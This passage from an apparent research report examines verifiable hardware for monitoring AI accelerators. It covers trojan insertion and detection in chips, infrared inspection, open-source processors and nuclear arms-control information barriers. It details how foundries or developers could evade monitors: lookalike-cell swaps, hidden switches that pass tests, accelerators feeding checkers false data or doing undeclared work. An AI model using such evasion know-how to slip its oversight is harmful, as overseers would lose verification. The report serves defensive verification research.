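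The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm one. One pair had a perfect score at 90 nm, one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm. The 65 nm library had none, but some of its pairs scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs were gates with opposite functions, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they are the same. These two gates can have almost identical structures.

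The researchers prepared layouts of Ibex, the open processor used in OpenTitan, to show what an attacker could do with such pairs. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged and required no new wiring. The researchers did not manufacture these layouts. Ordinary testing could expose this trojan, since any program that tried to do something forbidden would succeed. A stealthier version would need a trigger and many more swaps.

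Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish a perfectly matched pair of gates. Exposing the lowest metal layer from the front might not help either, because the contacts of an XOR and an XNOR gate can be in the same places there too. Imaging that reveals dopants might distinguish them, but it would be much more expensive.

Designers can avoid most of the problem, with almost no drawback, by telling the synthesis software not to use the lookalike cells. At 28 nm, this meant banning nine cell types. The Ibex layout grew by 0.013 per cent, its timing worsened by 0.047 per cent and its power use rose by 0.022 per cent. The foundry could still put a banned cell in the chip, but that cell would no longer resemble the one that belongs there.

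Designers can use the cell drawings in a PDK to find lookalike cells without dissecting a chip. If the PDK is open, anyone else can do the same and could also check the published netlist for banned cells. Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem will keep getting worse below 28 nm, but this is uncertain because the evidence comes from only four libraries.

### Leaving no room for a trojan

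Designers can also try to pack a layout so tightly that a foundry has no room to add anything. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested this in a contest using a 7 nm process. Four blue teams with 23 designers hardened the layouts of six cryptographic circuits. A red team of three then tried to insert 36 trojans. The teams worked only with layout files, and nobody manufactured or photographed the chips.

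The blue teams filled up to about 95 per cent of the available area. The winning team removed every large gap from one especially vulnerable layout, but the red team's software could reclaim space from the existing circuit. In its most aggressive mode, the software inserted every trojan into every protected layout. Most of the resulting layouts broke manufacturing rules or timing limits, and an attacker would have had to fix these violations before production.

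After the contest, the red team improved its software and attacked the three best teams' layouts again. Of 108 attempts, 18 produced a layout with no violations, compared with one during the contest. Each attempt took tens of minutes. Tight packing therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the need to inspect the finished chip.

The contest measured how easily a trojan fits but didn't test how hard it would be for an inspector to find. The 2023 study found all 16 examples of added logic, which was the easier kind of change to detect. But those chips were several generations older, and Knechtel and colleagues note that inspection gets harder as features shrink.

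### Photographing the chip that stays in use

Electron microscopy destroys its sample, so it cannot examine a chip that someone will go on to use. Huang (2023) introduced Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) inspection, which leaves the chip usable. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres, so a camera can photograph the lowest layers of a chip through its back. Huang later built a machine that scans a whole chip automatically in minutes, and he hopes that people with simpler equipment will compare their own pictures with its reference images.

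The wavelength of the light limits how much detail IRIS images can show. On a 130 nm chip, an inspector using IRIS has a reasonable chance of counting all the gates. At 22 nm, a gate may be only a few pixels wide, and bunnie studios estimates that an inspector could rule out additions larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the cells that store single bits. IRIS also shows very little of the wiring above the gates.

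Huang would combine the pictures with scan-chain tests. A scan chain lets a tester set and read a chip's registers, so the tester could load nine into a counter, let the clock tick once and check that the result is ten. But a malicious circuit can detect when a test is running and give the right answers only then. It would need a correct copy of the logic it replaced, plus extra gates to switch between the two. The IRIS pictures limit how many gates could go unnoticed, so the scan test has to be complicated enough that faking the right answers would take more gates than that.

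This combination should catch a simple swap of an XOR for an XNOR gate, because the chip would give a wrong answer in the scan test. It would be much less reliable against A2, which is tiny and stays inactive during ordinary tests. An inspector would still need an electron microscope to find A2.

In May 2026, bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* showed how infrared images can expose hidden memory. When a device starts securely, it can erase or hash all its known memory to make sure nothing malicious is left there. A few extra kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence of commands would escape this check without noticeably changing the chip's size or power use.

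Huang examined the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip with partly public source code. The images cannot show individual memory cells, but they clearly show each memory block and the circuits that serve its columns. The number of blocks matched the source code. A foundry able to customise a memory block might still add an extra row, and bunnie studios' *Archive for the ‘IRIS’ Category* (2026) calls the odds of detecting that "a coin toss". Inspection therefore reduces the possible hidden memory from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes. That is still enough to store a copy of a secret key, though the attacker would also have to hide the logic that uses it.

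IRIS only works well if the manufacturer cooperates. The chip's back has to be accessible and preferably polished to a mirror finish, and the tester needs the scan patterns, which companies usually keep secret. Companies also often disable the scan chain before sale because it can expose keys. Huang suggests letting buyers run the test before permanently disabling the chain themselves. In a flexHEG device, inspectors would also have to take the pictures before the secure enclosure is sealed.

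### How many chips to inspect

If inspection destroys the chip, inspectors can only take a sample. Suppose the foundry has altered a fraction *f* of the chips, and an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability *d*. A chip picked at random then reveals the tampering with probability *fd*, and fails to reveal it with probability 1 − *fd*. The chance that *n* chips in a row all fail to reveal it is (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, so:

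*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ*

For a 95 per cent chance, the inspectors need roughly 3 ÷ (*fd*) chips when *fd* is small. The exact numbers are:

| Share of chips altered | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 5 | 29 | No number is enough |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 | No number is enough |

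The formula assumes that the total number of chips is much larger than the sample. If it isn't, a somewhat smaller sample is enough. The sample also has to be random, and the foundry must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will take.

At 36 hours of microscope time per chip, as in the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about 15 months to image a sample of 299 chips and more than 12 years to image a sample of 2,995.

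A mask projects the same pattern onto wafer after wafer, so if the foundry has altered a mask, inspectors need to examine only one chip, provided the inspection is sure to recognise the change. This also applies to a dopant trojan built into the masks that determine where the dopants go.

A foundry could lower the share of altered chips by making a second set of masks, but this would cost more and involve more people. It could also alter only some of the copies on a single mask, since a mask for a small chip usually holds many copies side by side. If it altered one copy out of 25, only 4 per cent of the chips would carry the trojan, and inspectors would need 74 samples. They would need fewer if they examined a chip from every position on the mask.

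Petrie and Aarne see a related advantage in putting the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI accelerator. One set of masks would then produce both, so every accelerator would come with a guarantee processor. If the processors were separate, a cheater could divert some accelerators before the processors were fitted.

The column for *d* = 0 matters most for deciding how to spend money on inspection. If two cells look identical under the microscope, inspecting more samples won't help tell them apart. The same is true of a dopant change if the microscope shows only shapes. In these cases, the money should go into a method that can detect the change or a design that avoids lookalikes.

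For values of *d* between 0 and 1, the formula assumes that inspections succeed or fail independently. That is reasonable if dust sometimes hides the altered cell. But if the software can't distinguish the new cell from the old one, it will miss the change on every chip. The 2023 team's three misses out of six at 28 nm therefore don't mean that five samples would have been enough to find each change.

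Rival governments could each choose their own samples and examine them in their own laboratories, so neither would have to trust the other's results. They could also photograph every chip with infrared light before dissecting the samples. If the dissected chips matched the published layout, their infrared images could serve as a reference for checking the chips still in use, although this would reveal only fairly large differences.

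### What a published layout adds

All these comparisons need a reference. Many proposed tests use a *golden chip*, a copy known to be free of trojans. Knechtel and colleagues point out that a golden chip may not be available if the foundry is under suspicion, because the same foundry would have made it. Inspectors could instead reconstruct the whole circuit from photographs and work out what it does, but Hu and colleagues warn that this may take years for a modern chip with billions of transistors. Puschner and colleagues had the layout and needed only a few hours of computing per chip.

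A published layout lets anyone with a microscope compare a chip against it, including a government the designers would not have invited. If earlier checks have shown outsiders that the layout matches the RTL source code, and the chip matches the layout, they have good evidence about what the chip does, within the limits of both comparisons.

Foundries often prevent publication of a chip's layout, and Earl Grey's probably would, because the shapes of their library cells could help a competitor. Confidentiality also limited what Puschner and colleagues could release. Their public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, includes the microscope images, but its layouts show only the outlines of cells. Dorschel and colleagues could not warn the companies whose libraries contained lookalike cells, because the dataset does not name those companies.

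Yet this reduced layout was enough for other researchers to repeat and improve the search for replaced cells. The software needs a map of which type of cell belongs where, and it can learn what each type looks like from the photographs. A foundry might therefore allow such a map to be published even if it refused to release the full layout.

Such a map would not be enough to check the wiring. The images in the 2023 study showed only the bottom of the chip, so they might not have shown a connection that the foundry had moved in the metal layers above. To check those layers, inspectors need the full layout, a separate image of each layer, and a record of the foundry's legitimate changes, such as the metal that IHP added to the HEP chip.

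For now, designers can publish complete layouts most easily at 130 nm, where open PDKs exist. bunnie studios has overlaid the design files of one such chip on its infrared image, with each type of cell in a different colour. Huang expects processes around 22 to 28 nm to become more open within the next decade, but calls it a bet. Without a published layout or cell map for Earl Grey, an outsider could photograph the chip and perhaps check the number of memory blocks against the public RTL, but could not check the design gate by gate.

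## Can an openly built chip keep up with an AI accelerator?

The chips that outsiders can check most thoroughly are slow. Basilisk, whose source code, design tools and PDK are public, runs at 62 MHz on a 130 nm process. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators read their memory about 65,000 times as fast as Basilisk does. A guarantee processor built like Basilisk would have to monitor such an accelerator, and it would be far too slow for some of the jobs in the flexHEG proposal, though others need surprisingly little speed.

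### Three ways to use open hardware

The open part could be a guarantee processor inside a proprietary accelerator, which the accelerator's maker would build from published RTL. The processor would be as fast as the rest of the chip, and Petrie and Aarne note that signals that stay within a chip are much harder to tamper with. But the maker would use commercial tools and a confidential PDK, so outsiders could not rebuild the layout and would struggle to compare it with the finished silicon.

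The open part could instead be a separate chip, made on an older process and connected to the accelerator or its network controller. Students can now design simple chips of this kind. *Croc* (Zelioli, Sauter et al., 2026) describes a course in which 65 students completed 33 projects with an open 130 nm design flow. Thirty produced layouts that a foundry could manufacture, and five became chips. The Croc chip is only as capable as a microcontroller, the small processor found in household appliances, but it compares well with similar products made with closed tools. Rival governments could therefore each design their own monitoring chip.

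Nobody has yet built a fully open accelerator. The closest is Occamy, from the group that designed Basilisk. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two 12 nm *chiplets* (small chips that share one package) with 432 processor cores in total. Each chiplet has its own stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI accelerators use. Occamy's RTL is public, but much of the rest is closed.

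| | Open block inside a proprietary accelerator | Separate open chip (Basilisk) | Attempt at an open accelerator (Occamy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tools | Closed | Open, though the designers used a commercial program to estimate its speed | Closed: Synopsys software and commercial simulators |
| PDK and standard gates | Closed | Open, 130 nm | Closed: GlobalFoundries' 12 nm PDK and Arm's gates |
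| Interface circuits | Closed | Open but slow | Rambus's memory interface is closed; the link between chiplets is open |
| External memory | Closed | Ordinary memory chips, closed | Micron's HBM, closed |
| Foundry | Closed | IHP publishes its PDK, but outsiders still have to check what it makes | Closed |

Foundries have released open PDKs only for old processes. In November 2025, Scheffler and colleagues listed GlobalFoundries' at 180 nm, SkyWater's and IHP's at 130 nm, and a recent one from ICsprout at 55 nm. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (October 2024) adds a 90 nm one from SkyWater. No open PDK below 55 nm appears to have come out since these lists were published. Similarly, in the university projects described in *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026), a joint chip on a 22 nm process used commercial tools, while the Danish university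 DTU used an open flow for a 130 nm chip.

Leading accelerators are several process generations ahead. Blackwell Ultra is made on TSMC's 4NP, a 4 nm-class process, according to Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025).

A finer process also makes a chip harder to inspect with an infrared camera or an electron microscope. Moving a guarantee processor into a 4 nm accelerator would make it much faster, but outsiders would lose access to the design files and lose most of their ways to check the silicon.

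### What stands in the way of a fully open accelerator

A shortage of open RTL is not the main obstacle. In *RISC-V Silicon at Scale in Academia*, Zhang, Gürkaynak and colleagues count more than 70 chips from the same research programme, made on processes as fine as 7 nm.

Design tools are becoming less of an obstacle. *Open EDA Tools general version* (Martínez-Rodríguez, Pustakhod and colleagues, 2026) still reports major gaps between open and commercial tools, but Scheffler and colleagues expect that open tools will soon be able to handle all of their accelerator's logic, at least on mature processes. They were already using open tools to lay out Occamy's basic cluster of cores at 22 nm.

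Bertuletti (2025) describes the 22 nm chip, called SeyrITA, in conference slides. The chip is designed with Yosys and OpenROAD, and at 500 MHz it should perform one trillion operations a second with two clusters or two trillion with four. The group does not seem to have published measurements from a finished chip. Even if SeyrITA works, it will show only that open tools can handle a 22 nm design, because GlobalFoundries' PDK for that process is not open.

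Scheffler and colleagues see two harder obstacles, one of which is the lack of open PDKs for advanced processes. Designers cannot fix this because only the foundries can decide to publish the PDKs.

The other is the circuits that send data off the chip at high speed, known as *PHYs*. These turn bits into fast electrical signals and back. They are partly analogue, need expert designers, and must be designed for a particular process and set of tools. Open chips usually avoid the problem by using purely digital interfaces, which are much slower. Occamy's digital link between its chiplets carries 64 gigabits a second (Gb/s). Its memory interface uses Rambus's closed circuits and takes up a quarter of each chiplet. Efabless, a company that ran a chip-design service, has shown that designers can make partly analogue circuits with open PDKs, so open PHYs are possible in principle, though the old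 processes would still limit them.

Scheffler and colleagues are optimistic about the logic. They have outlined a 7 nm successor, Ogopogo, that would do 19 per cent more computing per square millimetre than Nvidia's B200 if both used the same process. They conclude that making the chips bigger would close most of the remaining performance gap.

That may be true for scientific computing, but it is misleading for AI. The comparison uses 64-bit numbers, while AI accelerators get most of their speed from numbers of 8 bits or fewer. In tests, Occamy performed 4.1 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about six times its 64-bit rate. With the same ratio, Ogopogo would reach about 62 trillion. Nvidia rates Blackwell at 5,000 trillion, around 80 times as many, on less than four times the silicon area. A redesign with more 8-bit circuits could narrow this gap, but bigger chips alone would not.

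### Encrypting 800 gigabits a second

FlexHEG's network version would place the guarantee processor in the network controller, as an interlock on the accelerator's data path. Petrie and Aarne would ideally like it to encrypt data at 800 or 1,600 Gb/s. The network controllers in Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems run at 800 Gb/s.

The proposed method, AES-GCM, encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits and adds a tag that reveals any alteration. Because it encrypts each block separately, many engines can work on one stream of data. Suppose an engine takes in one block per clock cycle and runs at 77 MHz, the speed that Basilisk's designers estimated before manufacture:

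*77 million blocks a second × 128 bits = 9.856 Gb/s*

*800 ÷ 9.856 = 81.2, so 82 engines*

The result depends heavily on the clock speed.

| Clock speed | Rate per engine | Engines for 800 Gb/s | Engines for 1,600 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 MHz, measured on Basilisk at normal voltage | 7.9 Gb/s | 101 | 202 |
| 77 MHz, estimated before manufacture | 9.9 Gb/s | 82 | 163 |
| 102 MHz, measured at raised voltage | 13.1 Gb/s | 62 | 123 |
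| 231 MHz, for a hypothetical chip built for encryption | 29.6 Gb/s | 28 | 55 |

The last row is there because Basilisk's clock speed is probably too low an estimate for an encryption chip. According to Sauter and colleagues, Basilisk's slowest path runs through 51 gates in its floating-point unit, which an encryption chip would not need. If the slowest path in an AES engine had a third as many gates, the engine might run about three times as fast.

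Other assumptions in the calculation are generous. One is that each engine takes in a block every cycle, which requires separate circuits for all 14 rounds of AES-256 and a circuit that computes the tags at the same rate. The calculation also covers only one direction. A network link sends and receives at the same time, so a chip that both encrypted and decrypted at full speed would need twice as many engines.

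Enough engines might fit on a large chip. At a rough guess of 100,000 gates each, 28 engines would need about two and a half times the logic in Basilisk, and 82 would need about seven times.

Getting the data in and out is much harder. Sauter and colleagues report that the finished Basilisk chip's link to other chips carries 62 megabits a second (Mb/s). Carrying 800 Gb/s in one direction would take almost 13,000 such links. Ramora, a planned 12 nm successor to Occamy, would have links that carry 4 Gb/s over each pair of wires. Even at that speed, 800 Gb/s would take 200 pairs in each direction, and the link circuits are for a process with no open PDK.

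An accelerator can do the same job fairly easily. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the data an H100 exchanges over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. The H100's NVLink traffic is several times what an 800 Gb/s network link carries. Blackwell's NVLink can carry 7,200 Gb/s in each direction, and encrypting data at that rate would take 731 engines running at 77 MHz.

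Petrie and Aarne allow for this problem. The guarantee processor does not have to encrypt the data itself if it can control a separate encryption engine "in a secure and trustworthy way". A slow open chip could generate the keys and load them into a fast, closed engine. It would then be hard to know that the engine does only what it should.

### Rechecking the accelerator's arithmetic

FlexHEG's other demanding target is for the random rechecking of declared calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one of the accelerator's *streaming multiprocessors*, the units that do most of its computing. They say a Blackwell chip has 192 of these units. They also say a slower guarantee processor could work.

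The figure of 192 seems to come from the wrong chip. In Nvidia's *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture*, it is the number in the full GB202, the largest Blackwell chip for graphics cards. Nvidia gives 160 for the full Blackwell Ultra, which is designed for data centres. The correction makes the target 20 per cent harder, because each multiprocessor does a larger share of the work:

*5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second ÷ 160 = about 31 trillion*

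For Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit format, the rate is three times as high.

An open chip running at 77 MHz would need about 203,000 simple circuits, each doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle, to match one multiprocessor. Even at 500 gates each, these circuits would take up about 90 times as much logic as Basilisk has. Eight Occamy systems, each with two 12 nm chiplets, would match the same multiprocessor.

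Catching a false declaration takes far less computing. Suppose an accelerator spends all its time multiplying matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. It could complete about 4,500 of these matrix multiplications a second at Blackwell's full speed. Each produces 67 million numbers, and checking one number takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. A single circuit at 77 MHz could recompute about two numbers from every matrix multiplication.

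Basilisk's connections would again limit how much it could check. To check one number, it needs a row from one matrix and a column from the other, about 16 kilobytes in all. Its 62 Mb/s link could support about 450 checks a second, or one number from every tenth multiplication. If a developer faked 1 per cent of the multiplications, and every number in the faked results was wrong, the chance of going undetected for one second would be about 1 per cent.

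So this kind of check requires much less than matching a whole multiprocessor, and speed is not the main problem. The checker also has to tolerate small differences, because accelerators round their results and may add numbers in a different order.

The main problem is that the checker may receive false data. An accelerator could skip the declared multiplication and compute only the one number that the checker requests, which takes almost no time. Reading the accelerator's memory directly would not solve this, because an attacker might falsify the readings. Checking results that the accelerator has already sent through the interlock would be safer, because it can no longer change them, but many intermediate results never leave the accelerator.

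Recomputing results also cannot rule out extra work, because an accelerator might do everything its owner declared and use its spare time for something else. Measuring its power use can help, since an accelerator that draws full power when it should be idle may be doing undeclared work.

### Jobs for a slow open chip

The table shows how a chip with Basilisk's speed and connections would handle the main flexHEG jobs. The power figure assumes a million 16-bit readings a second, which is probably more than a verifier needs.

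| Job | Approximate load | Could a chip like Basilisk do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing reports | A few kilobytes per report | Yes |
| Checking licences and updates | A few signatures every week or month | Yes |
| Measuring power | 16 Mb/s | Yes, with a circuit that converts the readings to numbers |
| Recording declared calculations | 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator | Yes, with external storage |
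| Checking one number from every tenth matrix multiplication | 60 Mb/s | Yes, if it receives honest data |
| Exchanging operation counts | 30 kilobytes per message for a thousand accelerators, 30 megabytes for a million | Only in small clusters |
| Encrypting all network traffic | 800 Gb/s in each direction | No |
| Redoing one multiprocessor's work | 31 trillion operations a second | No |

Tracking operation counts can become too much for the chip as the number of accelerators grows, because each message has to include the sender's full log. With a thousand accelerators, Basilisk's link could receive that log in about 4 milliseconds. With a million, it would take about 4 seconds, and accelerators training a model exchange data far more often than that. Petrie and Aarne suggest shortening the logs by having some devices summarise the counts for whole groups.

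An open chip would not have to store an accelerator's declared calculations itself. Three months of them from one accelerator would come to almost 80 gigabytes, far more than the chip could hold, but it could put the records in ordinary closed memory and keep only a hash of them in its own protected memory. If anyone altered the records, the hash would no longer match. The protected memory would have to be non-volatile, though, and the HEP project found no suitable open design for that.

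### What a closed fast path can hide

If a closed engine encrypts the traffic, the developer may fear that it leaks the developer's model or keys, while the verifier may fear that it sends data that never passes through the guarantee processor, perhaps to link two clusters that the developer declared as separate.

A slow open chip can check part of the engine's work. With the same key, counter and data, AES-GCM always produces the same output, so the open chip can encrypt a random sample of packets and compare its results with the engine's. This would expose an engine that used the wrong key or left much of the data unencrypted, but not one that encrypted everything correctly while leaking the key through tiny variations in packet timing.

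Petrie and Aarne also describe a way to detect altered traffic when the guarantee processor can't encrypt everything. When two devices connect, they privately share a key and a random seed. The seed determines which packets carry genuine tags and which carry fake ones, and an attacker can't tell them apart. The receiving device checks a random selection of the genuine tags. The encryption hardware would probably have to run constantly, or its activity might reveal which tags were genuine.

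One engine at 77 MHz could produce genuine tags for about one packet in 82. If the receiver checked all of these tags, an attacker who altered 245 packets would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection. This could deter large-scale tampering, but a single altered packet would usually get through. Petrie and Aarne would therefore always protect the most important messages, such as operation counts. The method also leaves the data unencrypted, so it would not satisfy a developer worried about spies on the network.

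Both kinds of sampling fail if closed hardware controls which data reaches the open chip. A malicious network controller could send a genuine packet to the guarantee processor and an altered one to the accelerator. The guarantee processor therefore needs direct access to the *buffer*, the memory that briefly holds data in transit, and outsiders need to be able to check that no data bypasses the buffer.

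Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to reduce the trust placed in the fast hardware. The first is to run the same instructions on guarantee processors from three manufacturers and accept the majority's answer, although one compromised processor might still sabotage the accelerator. The second is to use FPGAs, whose regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. The owner could load different versions of the same logic, so a foundry would not know in advance which part of the chip to alter. However, an FPGA fast enough for this traffic would still be a closed product with closed interface circuits.

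Another option is to open only the buffer and the logic that copies packets from it. This is a much smaller task than opening a whole network controller, and the controller's maker could publish the RTL for these parts without disclosing its PHYs. The slow open chip would then do the signing and sampling, while closed circuits carried the traffic. Outsiders would still have to confirm that the maker had built the published buffer and left no path around it, and they have few good ways to do that on an advanced process.

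## What did nuclear arms control learn about trusted electronics?

A slow monitoring chip is useful only if both sides trust it. Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have been trying to build electronics that both sides can trust for inspecting nuclear warheads. No treaty has yet used any of the resulting systems, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

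Past treaties mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty limiting warheads would need a way to confirm that a sealed container holds one. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays, which a detector can pick up from a few metres away. But a full measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design.

An *information barrier* is a device that takes the full measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only pass or fail. Some barriers check *attributes*, such as whether the container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Others compare the measurement with a *template* recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one inspectors picked at random from a missile. Template matching takes minutes, while attribute tests can take hours, but it requires storing a secret template.

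### Who was last alone with the device?

In arms control, the *host* owns the warheads and the inspector checks them, so they correspond to the prover and the verifier. Through *certification*, the host becomes confident that the barrier leaks nothing. Through *authentication*, the inspector becomes confident that the displayed result is true. (In computing, the same word usually means confirming a user's identity.)

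The inspector mainly fears a *hidden switch* that makes the barrier give correct results in tests and false ones in real inspections. Geelhood (2001) points out that testing alone would not reveal the switch unless the host supplied the signal that triggers it. The host fears a hidden transmitter or a fault that exposes the raw data.

Either side could resolve its own concerns about a device fairly easily if it didn't have to hand the device over afterwards. But *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) observes that both sides want the last private inspection. Whichever side goes last could undo what the other has checked. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019) turned this into a rule that a device counts as coming from the last party to have sole control of it. Under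 this rule, even an ordinary commercial instrument is the host's equipment if the host bought it and had it ready before the inspectors arrived.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how much access host countries had to inspectors' radiation detectors under New START, the recently expired treaty between the United States and Russia. The host received the equipment 30 days before an inspection, could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. The inspectors mostly just checked that the detector responded to a test source. This was tolerable because the detectors only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

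### The prototypes and their processors

Most of this table comes from a review in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019).

| System | Builder | Method | Processor | Software and openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB | US laboratories, for the Trilateral Initiative | Six attributes | Intel 386 and 486 | DOS and Windows |
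| AVNG | Russia's VNIIEF laboratory, with US laboratories | Three attributes | Two industrial PCs | Source code open to experts |
| TRIS | Sandia, a US weapons laboratory | Template | 586-class | DOS and custom code |
| UK–Norway device | British and Norwegian experts | Plutonium isotope ratio | 8-bit ATmega2560, 16 MHz | Software and schematics public |
| IBX | Princeton | Template | Zynq-7010, 866 MHz | Linux; software public, processor and board closed |
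| IBX II | Princeton | Template | 8-bit 6502, 1 MHz | Software and card schematics public |

The Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002) brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. AMS/IB needed five computers, four to collect data and a fifth to combine the results. TRIS used two computers in a protective enclosure. The system's "red" side handled the secret measurement and passed only the result to the "black" side, which communicated with the user.

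Sandia also built a "trusted processor", and scientists at VNIITF, another Russian weapons laboratory, evaluated it before designing their own. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues explain in *Trusted Processor* that complete documentation will expose a hidden switch in software but not in silicon, because nobody can quickly confirm that a chip matches its documents. They therefore assumed that any chip might contain a "shadow processor" and tried to keep the trigger signal from reaching it. A metal housing would block the signal, and detectors inside could wipe the memory if a signal got through. They rejected a jammer because an extra transmitter would itself arouse suspicion.

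VNIITF also made the device easy to examine. Its circuit boards had only two layers, so that every connection was visible. It had no operating system, and the programmers used assembly language so that the source code could produce only one version of the finished program. The display waited a fixed time before showing the result, because the calculation time might give clues about which isotopes were present.

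The UK–Norway project, launched in 2007, went furthest in publishing its work, but its microcontroller was still an ordinary commercial chip. Princeton's first IBX, built in 2015 around a ready-made measuring board called Red Pitaya, had the same problem with more of its parts. Anyone could read the software, but the processor, the board's circuit and the file that configured its programmable chip were all proprietary.

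### A processor too old to be suspect

For their next prototype, IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, about a thousandth as many as Basilisk, assuming four transistors per gate in Basilisk. They argue that such a limited computer leaves very little room for a backdoor. They also find it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw that could defeat an information barrier that had not yet been designed, and that nobody has found the flaw since.

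The 6502's original design files are not available. Enthusiasts reconstructed the circuit from photographs, and others built a working copy out of individual transistors. A chip this small can therefore be open in practice even if its makers never published the design.

IBX II works as follows:

1. A gamma ray produces a flash in a crystal, and the detector turns the flash into a voltage pulse. The pulse's height depends on the ray's energy.
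2. An added card measures the height, and the 6502 assigns the pulse to one of 256 energy channels.
3. The program adjusts the energy scale using the known gamma rays from pieces of welding rod that contain thorium.
4. After 262,144 counts, which take two to three minutes, the program merges the channels into twelve wide bins and compares them with the template.

The comparison is a chi-squared test. For each bin, the program takes the measured count *M* and the template's count *T*, and adds up the results:

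*χ² = sum of (M − T)² ÷ T*

Suppose the template has 20,000 counts in one bin. Chance will typically shift the measured count by about 140, which adds roughly 1 to the total, so a genuine item should score about 12. A bin that is off by 1,500 adds 112.5 on its own. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the pass mark at 100, and the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate the real one.

The test clearly separated 150 measurements of a cobalt source from 150 measurements of the same source with a little caesium added. The program took up about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to read in full. VNIITF had wanted at least 100 million calculations a second to analyse individual peaks in the spectrum, but IBX II needs far less computation because it compares only the spectrum's broad shape.

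However, these were small laboratory sources. Real warheads of the same type differ in age and manufacture, and a test loose enough to accept them all might also accept a good fake.

The argument from age also applies only to the old parts. Factories still make the 6502, so a state could pass off a new, altered chip as an old one. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to establish a chip's age or to compare X-ray images with the known circuit. The chip's 8-micrometre technology should make it much easier to inspect than any modern processor. But the added cards are new, and one contains a commercial converter chip that handles every pulse before the 6502 does. A hidden switch in the converter could falsify the measurement even if the 6502 worked correctly.

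The host would have objections too. The prototype can save full spectra to a floppy disk, a useful laboratory feature that would be unacceptable near a warhead. It also has to store the secret template, and Kütt and Glaser were considering punched cards for this.

### Designing and choosing the device together

The AVNG was the most serious joint US–Russian attempt to build an information barrier. *AVNG System Software* (Modenov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) lists a requirement that experts be able to examine the source code of both the programs and the operating system. The engineers first considered building the control electronics from individual components, but this was unreliable with more than a hundred signal lines (Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*). They switched to ready-made industrial modules, so inspectors had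 to take more of the hardware on trust.

VNIIEF demonstrated the finished system in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site and watched videos of each morning's measurements. To check that the videos were genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to wave at the camera and gave them unpredictable objects to film, such as an airline baggage tag. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that every plutonium measurement produced the right pattern of red and green lights.

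The AVNG showed full data for unclassified test items and only the lights for secret ones. It told them apart with optical sensors that detected grooves in the test containers. This protected the host, but it also gave the machine a legitimate way to detect a test, which a hidden switch would need. On the last day, the operators filled in a groove and measured a known source in secret mode. That was a better test, though the host still knew which source was inside.

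Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concludes that adversaries can design a system like AVNG together, but that this project took far too long and lost many of its staff. The Trilateral Initiative had ended seven years before the AVNG demonstration, without resolving how to authenticate equipment.

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives neither side's private inspection the final word:

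1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host examines and approves several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. The inspector's experts take the second copy apart. It has never measured a warhead, so it holds no secrets.
5. Both sides test the first copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

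Suppose the inspector dissects three of ten copies. If dissection always reveals tampering, the host's best choice is to alter two copies. There is then a 13 per cent chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and dissects only clean ones, and a 53 per cent chance that the host is caught. A covert adversary would probably not accept those odds. But the procedure requires somebody to guard every copy between steps, which MacArthur and colleagues warn could be cumbersome and expensive.

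Vavrek and colleagues tested another safeguard, for equipment that the inspector holds before the host does. The inspector runs the detector through a secret sequence of random settings, lends it to the host, and repeats the sequence when it is returned. This exposed two kinds of planted tampering, but it would probably miss a switch triggered by one particular signal.

### Inspecting in stages and splitting the supply

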